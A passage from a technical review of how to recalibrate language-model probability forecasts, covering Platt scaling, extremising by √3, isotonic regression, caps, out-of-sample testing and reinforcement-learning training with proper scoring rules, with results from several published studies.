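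Unshared evidence is a likely cause of compression in the human forecasts. The superforecasters did their own research, so each probably had evidence the others lacked, and taking the median doesn't remove the resulting compression. Even if hedging explains the whole difference between the two multipliers, it accounts for a factor of only 1.32 in the log odds, which would turn 75% into 81%.

The difference is also imprecise. A fixed multiplier of √3, or 1.73, gave the system a Brier score of 0.1076, and a fitted correction improved this only to 0.1071. A multiplier of 1.73 therefore fits the data almost as well as one of 2.27.

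Still, the comparison offers some support for hedging. Ten runs of one model probably share more information than a group of people, so their average should need less correction, yet the system's best multiplier was higher. Something else may have compressed its forecasts, such as hedging within each run or a weak reaction to news. Fitting a slope to the single runs would help show which. Alur and colleagues produced 50 runs per question for 1,610 market questions, so they should have the data to estimate it.

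### Telling the causes apart

An analyst can test for these causes by asking the model each question roughly ten times with the same articles, then fitting one slope to the single runs and another to their means. Repeating the test with separate searches shows the effect of unshared evidence, and repeating it with more news shows whether the forecasts react strongly enough. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach to human forecasts, with a model that separates bias, information and noise.

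The table shows what to expect from each cause alone, but in practice they can mask one another. A noisy model that hedges could have a slope near 1 in single runs, and its hedging would appear only after averaging across runs.

| Cause | One run | Average of many runs | After adding news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Slope above 1 | Slope above 1; mean and median similar | Slope stays above 1 |
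| Random error | Slope below 1; answers vary between runs | Slope rises and may exceed 1; median more extreme than mean near 0% and 100% | Answers vary less if the news is decisive |
| Unshared evidence | Slope near 1 | Slope above 1 for both mean and median | Slope falls towards 1 if every run receives all the evidence |
| Missing information | Slope near 1; forecasts near the base rate; low AUROC | Little change if every run lacks the same information | Forecasts spread out and AUROC rises; slope stays near 1 |
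| Weak reaction to news | Slope near 1 before the news | Slope near 1 before the news | AUROC rises but forecasts move too little, so slope rises above 1 |

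## How to recalibrate forecasts and check that it helped

A user can correct compressed forecasts without knowing what compressed them, by fitting a formula to past forecasts and their outcomes. The formula will also correct new forecasts if they have the same fault, but often they don't. Multiplying the log odds by √3 improved the Bridgewater system's forecasts but slightly worsened GPT-5.1's, and corrections that worked on questions from two platforms made calibration worse on a third platform. Before relying on a correction, the user should check that it improves forecasts on later questions that were not used to fit it.

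### Platt scaling and the factor of √3

The usual method is Platt scaling, which reuses the regression that measures the calibration slope. The analyst estimates the intercept a and the slope b from resolved questions, then converts each new forecast p into a corrected forecast p′:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p).

The same formula in probabilities is

p′ = eᵃpᵇ / (eᵃpᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ).

*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) swaps the letters, using a for the slope and b for the intercept, so anyone copying published coefficients should check which convention the paper uses.

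Extremising with a fixed factor is Platt scaling with an intercept of zero and a slope chosen in advance. Alur and colleagues use √3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) proposed for combining several forecasts. A fixed factor needs no resolved questions and can't overfit a benchmark, so they preferred it to the factor that best fitted their own data. But it may be wrong for a particular forecaster.

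The table shows the effect of √3 on three forecasts. The last column gives the real frequency above which the correction improves the expected Brier score. This frequency is halfway between the original and corrected forecasts.

| Stated | Corrected | Logarithmic score if the event fails, before | After | Correction helps if events happen more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | −0.92 | −1.10 | 63% of the time |
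| 85% | 95% | −1.90 | −3.05 | 90% of the time |
| 97% | 99.8% | −3.51 | −6.02 | 98.4% of the time |

The correction is riskiest for the 97% forecast. It improves the logarithmic score by 0.028 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.5 if it doesn't, so one failure cancels the gains from about 90 successes. Under the Brier score, one failure cancels the gains from about 60.

Multiplying the log odds by √3 is exactly right for a forecaster whose calibration slope is 1.73. For forecasts between 60% and 85%, the break-even frequencies correspond to a slope of about 1.3. Below roughly that slope the correction does harm, even to forecasters who are mildly compressed, with slopes between 1 and 1.3.

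When a corrected probability is right, the expected improvement in the Brier score is the square of the change. Moving 75% to 87% improves the expected score by 0.014, while moving 97% to 99.8% improves it by less than 0.001. This fits Alur and colleagues' finding that the Bridgewater system's largest improvements were among forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. A better Brier score after extremising is therefore mostly evidence about the middle of the scale and gives little evidence on whether 97% should become 99.8%.

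A correction that changes only the slope can't remove yes-bias, because it leaves a 50% forecast at 50%. Suppose that events a model puts at 29%, 50% and 75% happen 12%, 25% and 50% of the time. Multiplying the log odds by √3 gives 17%, 50% and 87%. The lowest forecast improves, the middle one is as wrong as before, and the highest gets worse. Adding an intercept of −1.1 to the log odds instead would correct all three. But if most questions resolve No, most forecasts will be low ones that multiplying by √3 improves, and the average score may get better even though the model has no compression.

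### Extremising several runs at once

A system that runs a model n times can average the log odds of the runs and multiply the average by a factor d:

logit(p′) = (d/n) Σ logit(pᵢ).

Alur and colleagues show that this is Platt scaling of the geometric mean. Let G be the geometric mean of the probabilities of Yes, which is the nth root of their product, and let H be the geometric mean of the probabilities of No. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the average log odds equal ln(G/H). G and H generally add up to less than 1, so they need rescaling. Dividing G by G + H gives a probability g whose odds are still G/H, and whose log odds are therefore the average. The formula becomes

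logit(p′) = d·logit(g),

which is Platt scaling with a slope of d and an intercept of zero.

For example, three runs with forecasts of 70%, 80% and 95% give G = 0.810 and H = 0.144, so g is 85%. The ordinary mean is 82%. Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns the 85% into 95% and the 82% into 93%. The same factor therefore produces more extreme forecasts when the system averages log odds than when it averages probabilities. A single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% would also make the average log odds infinite, regardless of the other forecasts.

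The Bridgewater system did slightly better when Alur and colleagues applied √3 to the ordinary mean (0.1076) than to the average log odds (0.1085). Platt scaling was also more practical for them because it works on a single number, such as the supervisor model's revised forecast.

### Isotonic regression and separate offsets

Isotonic regression doesn't assume that the calibration curve has a particular shape. It finds the function m that minimises

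Σ (m(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, on the condition that m never decreases as the forecast rises. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts each at 10%, 20% and 30%, and 4, 12 and 8 of the events happen. The last two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them. It converts 10% to 4%, and both 20% and 30% to 10%.

This flexibility can correct a model that is too extreme at one end of the scale and too cautious at the other, which a single slope can't do. However, the method needs more data, and merging groups removes distinctions between forecasts. It is also risky at the ends of the scale. If none of the events in the lowest group happened, the method converts every forecast in that group to 0%, and if a later event in that group does happen, its forecast scores minus infinity under the logarithmic score.

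Computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a version of Platt scaling for benchmarks that combine several sources of questions. It has one slope and one intercept for all questions, plus an offset δₛ for each source s:

logit(p′) = a + δₛ + b·logit(p).

The fitting procedure adds a penalty of λΣδₛ² to the logarithmic loss, with λ set to 1, to keep the offsets small unless the data strongly support larger ones. The penalty is necessary because some sources have very few questions. Murphy's test set had only ten from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and all ten resolved No. Without a penalty, the best offset for that source would be minus infinity, which would turn all its forecasts into 0%. If the model had forecast 10% on all ten and the loss is a sum over questions, the penalised offset would be about −0.36, lowering those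 forecasts to 7%.

Offsets can remove a yes-bias that affects only some sources. Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, they can also change the ranking of questions from different sources. For instance, an offset of −0.5 lowers a 45% forecast to 33%, below a 40% forecast from a source with no offset.

But an offset can't correct forecasts that are too extreme on one source and too cautious on another. That would take a separate slope for each source, and more data to estimate it. A source may also be too broad a category for a single offset. Murphy found that 99% of ForecastBench's Wikipedia questions about swimming records resolved Yes, compared with 1% of those about whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%, so no single offset would suit both.

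### A calibrator that reads the question

All these formulas treat two 70% forecasts from the same source identically, even if one is about a treaty and the other about a company. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, instead trained a small language model to read the question along with the original forecast. They call it the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. For each question it gives two numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over the event's possible probabilities:

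p ~ Beta(α, β), and the outcome is Yes with probability p.

The corrected forecast is the mean of this distribution, α/(α + β). Its variance,

αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)),

measures how uncertain the calibrator is about the probability itself. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and 7 percentage points. In practice, the calibrator combines five Beta distributions, which allows for cases where opinion divides into camps.

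The calibrator can't learn the width of the distribution from outcomes alone, since both examples predict Yes 60% of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, they used the spread of individual users' forecasts. Polymarket has only a price, so they used the range of prices over the life of the market. That range is a weaker measure of disagreement, because news can move the price a lot even if traders agree throughout.

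One study trained a calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The study fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on a separate set of questions from the months in between. The models' original forecasts were overconfident, so a good correction here had to make them less extreme.

Claude Sonnet 4's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both lowered it to 0.129, and the new calibrator lowered it to 0.125. The two older methods therefore achieved about four-fifths of the new calibrator's improvement without training a language model. They left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.723 and 0.724, while the calibrator raised it from 0.723 to 0.742 because it could adjust each forecast according to the question's subject.

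A version of the calibrator that was never given Claude's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.140, better than Claude's original 0.146, but it was much worse at ranking the questions, with an AUROC of 0.650. A model with only a billion parameters could thus beat Claude's Brier score mainly by learning how often different kinds of question resolve Yes. Much of the improvement from recalibration in this test may come from knowledge of base rates.

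The comparison may also be slightly unfair to Platt scaling. Dai and colleagues applied it to the probability itself, using logit(p′) = A·p + B, whereas the usual version uses the log odds. Their version can't leave a full range of forecasts unchanged, even if they are already calibrated. With A = 4 and B = −2, for example, 50% stays at 50%, but 0% becomes 12% and 100% becomes 88%. When they applied it to a model already trained for forecasting, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.046 to 0.061. The usual version leaves forecasts unchanged when the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so it should do less damage to forecasts that are already well calibrated.

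### Corrections that don't transfer

Dai and colleagues then tried the same corrections on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which supplied none of the fitting data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Correction | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE, Metaculus and Polymarket | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
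| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Both standard methods improved forecasts on the original platforms but made them worse on Kalshi. The model picked the right side of 50% on only 61% of the Kalshi questions, compared with 80% of the others, so a slope and intercept suited to the easier questions were wrong for Kalshi. The new calibrator still helped there, probably because it could adjust to the subject of each question. However, this result comes from only one new platform, and Dai and colleagues had filtered its questions by topic and trading volume in a similar way to the original ones.

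The Bridgewater results show a milder version of the same problem. Alur and colleagues compared corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions, starting from the plain mean of ten runs, which scored 0.1140. They fitted some corrections to ForecastBench, leaving out each forecast in turn, and others to the older dataset that Halawi and colleagues released.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on the older dataset |
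|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

When fitted on the older dataset, Platt scaling lost about half of its improvement and isotonic regression lost about six-sevenths. Isotonic regression is more flexible, so it had fitted more patterns specific to the older questions. The fixed factor of √3 did better than any correction fitted on other data, which is a good reason to use it when no relevant data is available. But that result depends on √3 happening to be close to the best factor for this system.

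The exact gain from the √3 correction is also unclear. The table's score of 0.1076 matches that of the complete Bridgewater system, which includes the supervisor. With the supervisor but no correction, the system scored 0.1125. If the table's figure includes the supervisor's changes, the correction improved the score by 0.0049 rather than 0.0064.

### Why results differ between systems

Metaculus reported the largest improvement for a group of forecasting bots. Recalibrating the bots from early 2025 lowered their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. If the corrected forecasts were calibrated, recalibration must have moved a typical forecast by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 8 for an improvement of 0.0064. An improvement of this size could come from removing compression, overconfidence or yes-bias, so the result supports recalibration in general but not extremising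 in particular.

Murphy found that neither ordinary Platt scaling nor the version with offsets produced a statistically clear overall gain for a more recent agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent searches the web for up to ten steps and keeps a running summary of its probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy ran it five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions and combined the results before applying each method.

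The validation method makes this negative result more convincing. Murphy fitted each correction to all the forecasts except the one under test. Many of the questions have several deadlines, such as whether a share price will be higher after 7, 30 and 90 days, so the fitting data often included other deadlines for the same question. The outcomes for these deadlines tend to be the same, so the test favoured the correction. The correction still didn't clearly help, so there was probably little to correct.

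However, the same flaw also weakens the evidence for an improvement. In preliminary tests on a different model, Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.7 points when the agent had market prices and by 1.5 points when it didn't. With offsets, the gains were 1.0 and 1.8 points. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so at an index of 70, a gain of 1.8 points corresponds to lowering the Brier score by about 0.01. The gains were probably larger without market prices because forecasts that follow a fairly well-calibrated price need less correction.

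In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that applying √3 had worsened GPT-5.1's Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Their paper shares an author with the Bridgewater study and uses the same formula. The results most likely differ because Yuan and colleagues seem to have corrected single runs, which averaging had not compressed. Applying √3 to the average of their ten runs would be a simple test of this explanation.

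Other differences could matter. The Bridgewater system used o3 on questions from 2024, while Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5.1 on questions from May to July 2026. They told the model in the prompt that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. This might have improved its calibration, but it might also have made the model hedge, in which case √3 should have helped.

The two results may not conflict much. If √3 typically moves a forecast by 8 points, and the events happen about 20% or 80% of the time, the standard error of the change in Brier score is roughly 0.003 for the Bridgewater test and 0.002 for the GPT-5.1 test. The Bridgewater gain is then about two standard errors and the GPT-5.1 loss about one. Dependence between questions would make both results less certain. The GPT-5.1 result is good evidence against a large gain from √3, but only weak evidence that the factor does harm.

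Yuan and colleagues also tried making forecasts less extreme. Each question belonged to a group of about seven related ones, including its opposite. They moved each forecast towards its group's average, and further when repeated runs disagreed more. This improved the score slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1503. A version that allowed for noise to differ between questions scored 0.1492. But applying the basic rule to log odds worsened the score to 0.1552.

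These results don't show that GPT-5.1 should move its forecasts towards 50%, because a group's average can be far from 50%. The rule also uses information from the related questions, which a formula for single forecasts doesn't use. In another test, Yuan and colleagues reduced every probability by the same proportion, and the score improved to 0.1498. This suggests a slight yes-bias, which the √3 adjustment couldn't have corrected. All the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

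Murphy tested a similar idea by moving forecasts towards 50% when the five runs disagreed. The best setting was no movement. The rule had no way to make forecasts more extreme, so this test couldn't show whether extremising would have helped.

### Capping extreme forecasts

Bot makers disagree about whether extremising helps. In Metaculus's survey of prize-winning bots, capping extreme forecasts was associated with success. Capping moves forecasts in the opposite direction from extremising, by replacing any forecast below a lower limit or above an upper limit with that limit. Murphy's agent, for example, can't submit a forecast below 2% or above 98%.

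Capping and extremising can both be useful because they affect different parts of the scale. Extremising helps most with forecasts such as 30% and 70%, which a cap doesn't change. A cap limits the damage from rare but severe misses on forecasts near 0% and 100%, where extremising helps very little.

Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, so confident misses matter. On its scale, where the logarithm is multiplied by 100, a bot that forecasts 99.8% loses about 620 points if the event doesn't happen. Capping the forecast at 98% reduces that loss to 390 points, but lowers the score by 1.8 points each time the event happens. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about 0.8% of such forecasts fail.

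A bot can easily fail that often for reasons unrelated to its judgement of the event. It may misread the resolution criteria or use a wrong figure, as Phil Godzin's bot did with Nvidia's market value. Extremising makes these mistaken forecasts more extreme along with the good ones. If a mistake produces a forecast of 3%, multiplying the log odds by √3 turns it into 0.2%.

The survey doesn't prove that caps caused the success. It covers a small number of bots, and makers who add a cap may also be more careful in other ways. A cap is a poor choice for anyone who needs forecasts of very unlikely events, since a 2% minimum makes a risk of 1 in 1,000 look twenty times as large. A system that uses both a cap and the √3 adjustment should apply the cap last, because applying √3 to a forecast capped at 98% raises it to 99.9% and removes the cap's protection.

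### Testing a correction before using it

The analyst should split the resolved questions by date, fit the correction on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones. All forecasts about one event should go on the same side of the split, including those for versions of a question that differ only in their deadline. The forecasts used for fitting must come from the same process as the ones that need correcting. For example, a slope fitted to single runs is wrong for the average of ten runs, as is one fitted to forecasts made without news search when the system now has it.

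Using every question that has resolved so far can make forecasts look biased when they aren't. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and these can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. Suppose 100 such questions run until December and 20 of the events will happen. By June, perhaps ten have resolved, all Yes. An intercept fitted to those ten would raise every forecast. The analyst should include only questions whose deadlines have passed, whether or not they resolved early.

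The amount of data should determine how many parameters the analyst estimates. If forecasts are already calibrated, fitting a slope and an intercept to n questions will improve the average logarithmic score on those questions by about 1/n and worsen it on new questions by about the same amount. With 100 questions, that is about 0.01. If a model's forecasts are mostly near 20% and 80% and its true slope is 1.3, a perfect correction would improve the score by only about 0.012, so 100 questions would barely be enough to make the correction worthwhile. Isotonic regression or separate offsets would need far more.

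On the later questions, the analyst mainly compares the corrected forecasts with the uncorrected ones. The analyst calculates the change in score on each question and bootstraps those changes, resampling whole events rather than single questions. It is sensible to test both √3 and a fitted correction, but trying many formulas and keeping the best tends to select one that did well by chance. Distinguishing a Brier improvement of 0.006 from zero takes roughly 450 independent questions. With fewer, the result is likely to be inconclusive, and it is then reasonable to leave the forecasts uncorrected unless there is good outside evidence of compression.

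The test should include the logarithmic score as well as the Brier score, because a correction can improve forecasts in the middle of the scale while making those near 0 and 1 worse. If one score improves and the other worsens, the analyst should look at the most extreme forecasts separately and consider capping them. Platt scaling should leave the AUROC unchanged. If it changes, the cause is probably an error in the code or a negative slope.

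A correction that passes the test can still go out of date. A new model, a different prompt, more runs or a new mix of questions can change the slope or the intercept. Gupta and Ramdas propose updating the slope and intercept after every outcome. In one of their simulations, the share of Yes outcomes fell gradually from 95% to 5%. The original model became steadily less accurate, while the updated correction adapted well. They prove that the method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed slope and intercept as forecasts accumulate. The guarantee is weak for small samples. For 1,000 forecasts and a slope of up to 2, it allows an extra logarithmic loss of nearly 0.4 per question.

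They also found that simply refitting the correction about once every hundred outcomes worked well in practice. Their method assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. Forecasting questions can take months to resolve, so an automatic update would be based mostly on questions that resolve quickly and would adjust late to a new model. After a known change, it is safer to suspend the old correction and collect new forecasts than to wait for the updates to catch up.

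Anyone comparing a corrected model with people should correct the people's forecasts too. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. The plain mean of the Bridgewater system's runs scored worse, at 0.1140, but the corrected system scored better, at 0.1076, so correcting only the system reversed the order. Alur and colleagues then applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' median as well, and the system stayed ahead even with the scaling factor that most favoured the superforecasters. The system's lead over the uncorrected median was not statistically significant, and correcting the median made that lead smaller.

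## Training a model to state calibrated forecasts

Recalibration adjusts a model's forecasts but leaves the model unchanged. A developer with access to the model's weights can instead train it on resolved questions and reward it for accurate probabilities. In most published tests, this improved both accuracy and calibration. Few of the tests show whether training changed the slope, the intercept or discrimination. One trained model was worse calibrated than its base model on questions from a new platform.

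### Rewarding accurate probabilities

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a typical method. The developer takes a resolved question and collects news headlines from before a chosen forecast date. The model reads them and writes four answers, each with its reasoning and a probability. Each answer's reward is its negative Brier score. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, in proportion to how far each reward is from the average of the four.

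Suppose the four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event has a 70% chance.

| Forecast | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't | Average result | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 | −0.64 |
| 60% | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 | −0.09 |
| 70% | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 | +0.28 |
| 90% | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 | +0.46 |

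When the event happens, training reinforces the 90% forecast most, although the true probability is 70%. Over many such questions, the large penalties when the event doesn't happen outweigh those gains. The Brier score is strictly proper, so the average reward is highest for a forecast that matches the true probability. Forecasting 70% gives an average reward of −0.210, compared with −0.294 for 99%.

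A reward of 1 for being on the right side of 50% would never correct a model that forecasts 99% for events that happen 70% of the time, because every forecast above 50% earns the same 0.7 on average.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) tested the same contrast on questions such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, where the model names an answer and states its confidence. Rewarding accuracy alone led to poor calibration, while rewarding only a version of the Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that score, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns on average only 0.01 more than answering "Unknown", so training gave little reward for such guesses. Adding the two rewards together raises the gain to 0.11, and the expected reward is still highest when the stated confidence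 matches the chance of being right. With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

The table's last column shows the effect of GRPO's rescaling step, which divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* attributes overconfidence to this step. In the example, the rewards vary less when the event happens than when it doesn't, so the division increases the gains from overconfidence relative to the penalties. Training then favours a forecast of 90%, as if the event's chance were about 85%. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for questions with several outcomes. The distortion can also flatten forecasts, though in their experiments it made them too extreme. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 39% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90% after training with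 the division, compared with 8% without it.

Strictly proper scores also differ in which errors they penalise most. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained GPT-OSS-120b with five of them. The logarithmic reward gave the lowest ECE, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier reward and 0.110 before training. A score that penalises errors near 50% most reduced ECE only to 0.095. The logarithmic reward suits long shots, but its large penalties can make training less stable.

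### What training changed

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had a model write several forecasts for each Polymarket question, then used DPO to train it on pairs of forecasts, favouring the one closer to the outcome. This ranking ignores the size of each error. Among events with a 70% chance, a forecast of 99% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% seven times out of ten, so the method could encourage overconfidence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from this study and its successor at 5–10%, which doesn't show whether calibration improved.

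The next table gives results for four models trained with rewards that depend on the size of the error. The first, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, comes from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The figures for OpenForecaster, Chandak and colleagues' model, come from an independent test by Dai and colleagues. Lightning Rod Labs published the figures for its own model, Foresight-32B.

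| Base model | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | About 110,000, mostly synthetic | 1,265 | 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.089 → 0.054 | Not reported |
| GPT-OSS-120b, Brier reward | 7,076 | 965 | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 | 0.725 → 0.751 |
| Qwen3-8B (OpenForecaster) | About 54,000 | 1,614 | 0.185 → 0.157 | 0.164 → 0.084 | 0.633 → 0.663 |
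| Qwen3-32B (Foresight-32B) | Under 10,000 | 251 | 0.253 → 0.199 | 0.192 → 0.060 | Not reported |

Training improved discrimination in both models with a reported AUROC, which Platt scaling could not have done. None of these results includes a slope or an intercept. OpenForecaster's slope probably rose towards 1, because Dai and colleagues found the base model overconfident. GPT-OSS-120b's shift towards low probabilities could reflect a change in the slope, the intercept or both.

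The ECE gives a rough estimate of how much of the other two models' improvement came from calibration. If every group of forecasts missed by the same amount, the reliability term would be the square of the ECE. Better calibration would then account for about 0.005 of the DeepSeek model's 0.023 improvement and 0.033 of Foresight's 0.054. The rest would come from better discrimination or, for the DeepSeek model, fewer unusable answers, which the study scored as 0.25.

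The Foresight test was live, with every forecast made on 25 July 2025, so leaked outcomes are not a concern. However, it excluded markets priced below 5% or above 95%, so it provides little evidence about long shots.

A lower calibration error doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it run its own searches. On 265 later questions, its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, although the untrained model had answered only 79% of them. The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both, so compression can't have been the trained model's only fault.

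Ye and colleagues separated the search for evidence from the forecast. They saved the articles their model found before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each set. Given the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better, on the multi-outcome scale of 0 to 2. The articles found after training improved the scores of all four models that read them, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the model used the evidence, which includes understanding the articles better as well as choosing better-calibrated numbers.

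Two other projects provide less evidence about calibration. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That is an improvement of about 0.05 in the average logarithmic score. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. The post reports no measure of calibration or discrimination, so the improvement could have come from reducing any of the three faults.

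In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on live questions due to resolve the next day. They issued 500 questions a day for eight days, and typically discarded about a third because they could not retrieve the outcomes in time. Brier scores and ECE improved during training, but the paper shows them only as curves and doesn't separate slope, intercept and discrimination. The models' searches could also return market prices, so the models may have partly learned to find and copy those prices.

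### Noise, repeated training and leaks

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable, so training needs many questions. For an event with a 70% chance, forecasting 80% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by 0.01, but raises the reward by 0.05 whenever the event happens. It takes about 340 such questions for the average drop in reward to reach twice its standard error. Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't remove this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

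Progress during training can be uneven. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,024 questions and tested it on later ones. The Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.174 after one pass through the questions, worsened to 0.193 halfway through the second, and ended at 0.171. Stopping halfway through the second pass would have lost most of the improvement. It is sensible to save several versions, choose between them on validation questions, and test the chosen version on questions not used in the choice.

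Training on the same questions repeatedly can also cause overconfidence. Once a model has learned how a question resolved, it scores best on the next pass by answering 0% or 100%, even if a reasonable forecast would have been less certain. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports severe overfitting from this and uses each question only once. OpenForecaster improved over five passes, so the risk depends on the method and data. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* recommends stopping early if forecasts drift towards 0% or 100%.

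Leaked answers do more damage in training than in testing, because the model can learn to rely on them. Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles and found that over 40% of those they selected contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, but training on the same number improved it after they rewrote the questions to remove the leaks.

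Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but later training questions, and the research attached to them, could have revealed what happened in that quarter. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from hindsight. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* avoided this by testing only on forecasts dated after the last training outcome.

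Calibration may also not carry over to a different kind of question. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on open-ended questions, its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus did not improve. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones. Training on a mixture of both worked best overall, so the training questions should resemble those the model will answer.

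### Training compared with correction

Dai and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison between training and isotonic regression. Besides OpenForecaster, they tested Future-as-Label-32B, another Lightning Rod model, made by training Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with a logarithmic reward. The first three columns of figures are for questions from Metaculus and Polymarket.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
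|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Trained (Future-as-Label-32B) | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.677 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.633 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.638 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| Trained (OpenForecaster) | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.663 | 0.244 | 0.093 |

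On Metaculus and Polymarket, the correction matched or beat training on the Brier score, while training improved discrimination more. Isotonic regression also lowered the trained models' Brier scores, to 0.134 for Future-as-Label and 0.139 for OpenForecaster. On Kalshi, OpenForecaster improved on its base model in every respect, but training made Future-as-Label more miscalibrated and lowered its AUROC from 0.651 to 0.638. The two models differ in size, training data and reward, so the comparison doesn't show why only one of them improved on the new platform.

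The comparison gives the correction an advantage on the original platforms, because the correction was fitted to data from them from just before the test period. The trained models had learned mainly from questions generated from news, with earlier cutoffs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for a fairer test with the same model, data and computing budget for both methods.

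Training a model costs far more than fitting a slope and an intercept, which takes a few hundred resolved questions and seconds on an ordinary computer. Chandak and colleagues estimate that OpenForecaster's final training run took about 1,000 hours on H100 chips, and that their experiments took about 20,000 hours in all. Creating the questions cost $3,000. But training a small model can pay for itself if it replaces an expensive one. Afifi and colleagues put the cost of a forecast at about 1 cent for their model and 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.5.

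A correction is also easier to replace. When a better base model comes out, the developer has to repeat the training, and may need new questions because the old outcomes may be in the new model's training data. The correction will probably need refitting too, but that takes far less data.

Changing the prompt is cheaper still, but rewording it made little difference in Yang and colleagues' tests.

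Correcting a model's forecasts after it makes them is better than training for anyone who uses a commercial model without access to its weights, or who expects to change models often. Correction is also enough when the model already ranks events well by likelihood and only its probabilities are wrong. Training makes more sense when poor ranking is the main problem and the developer has thousands of suitable questions and many forecasts to make. The developer should then measure the trained model's calibration slope and intercept on later questions, and fit a new correction if the forecasts are still miscalibrated.
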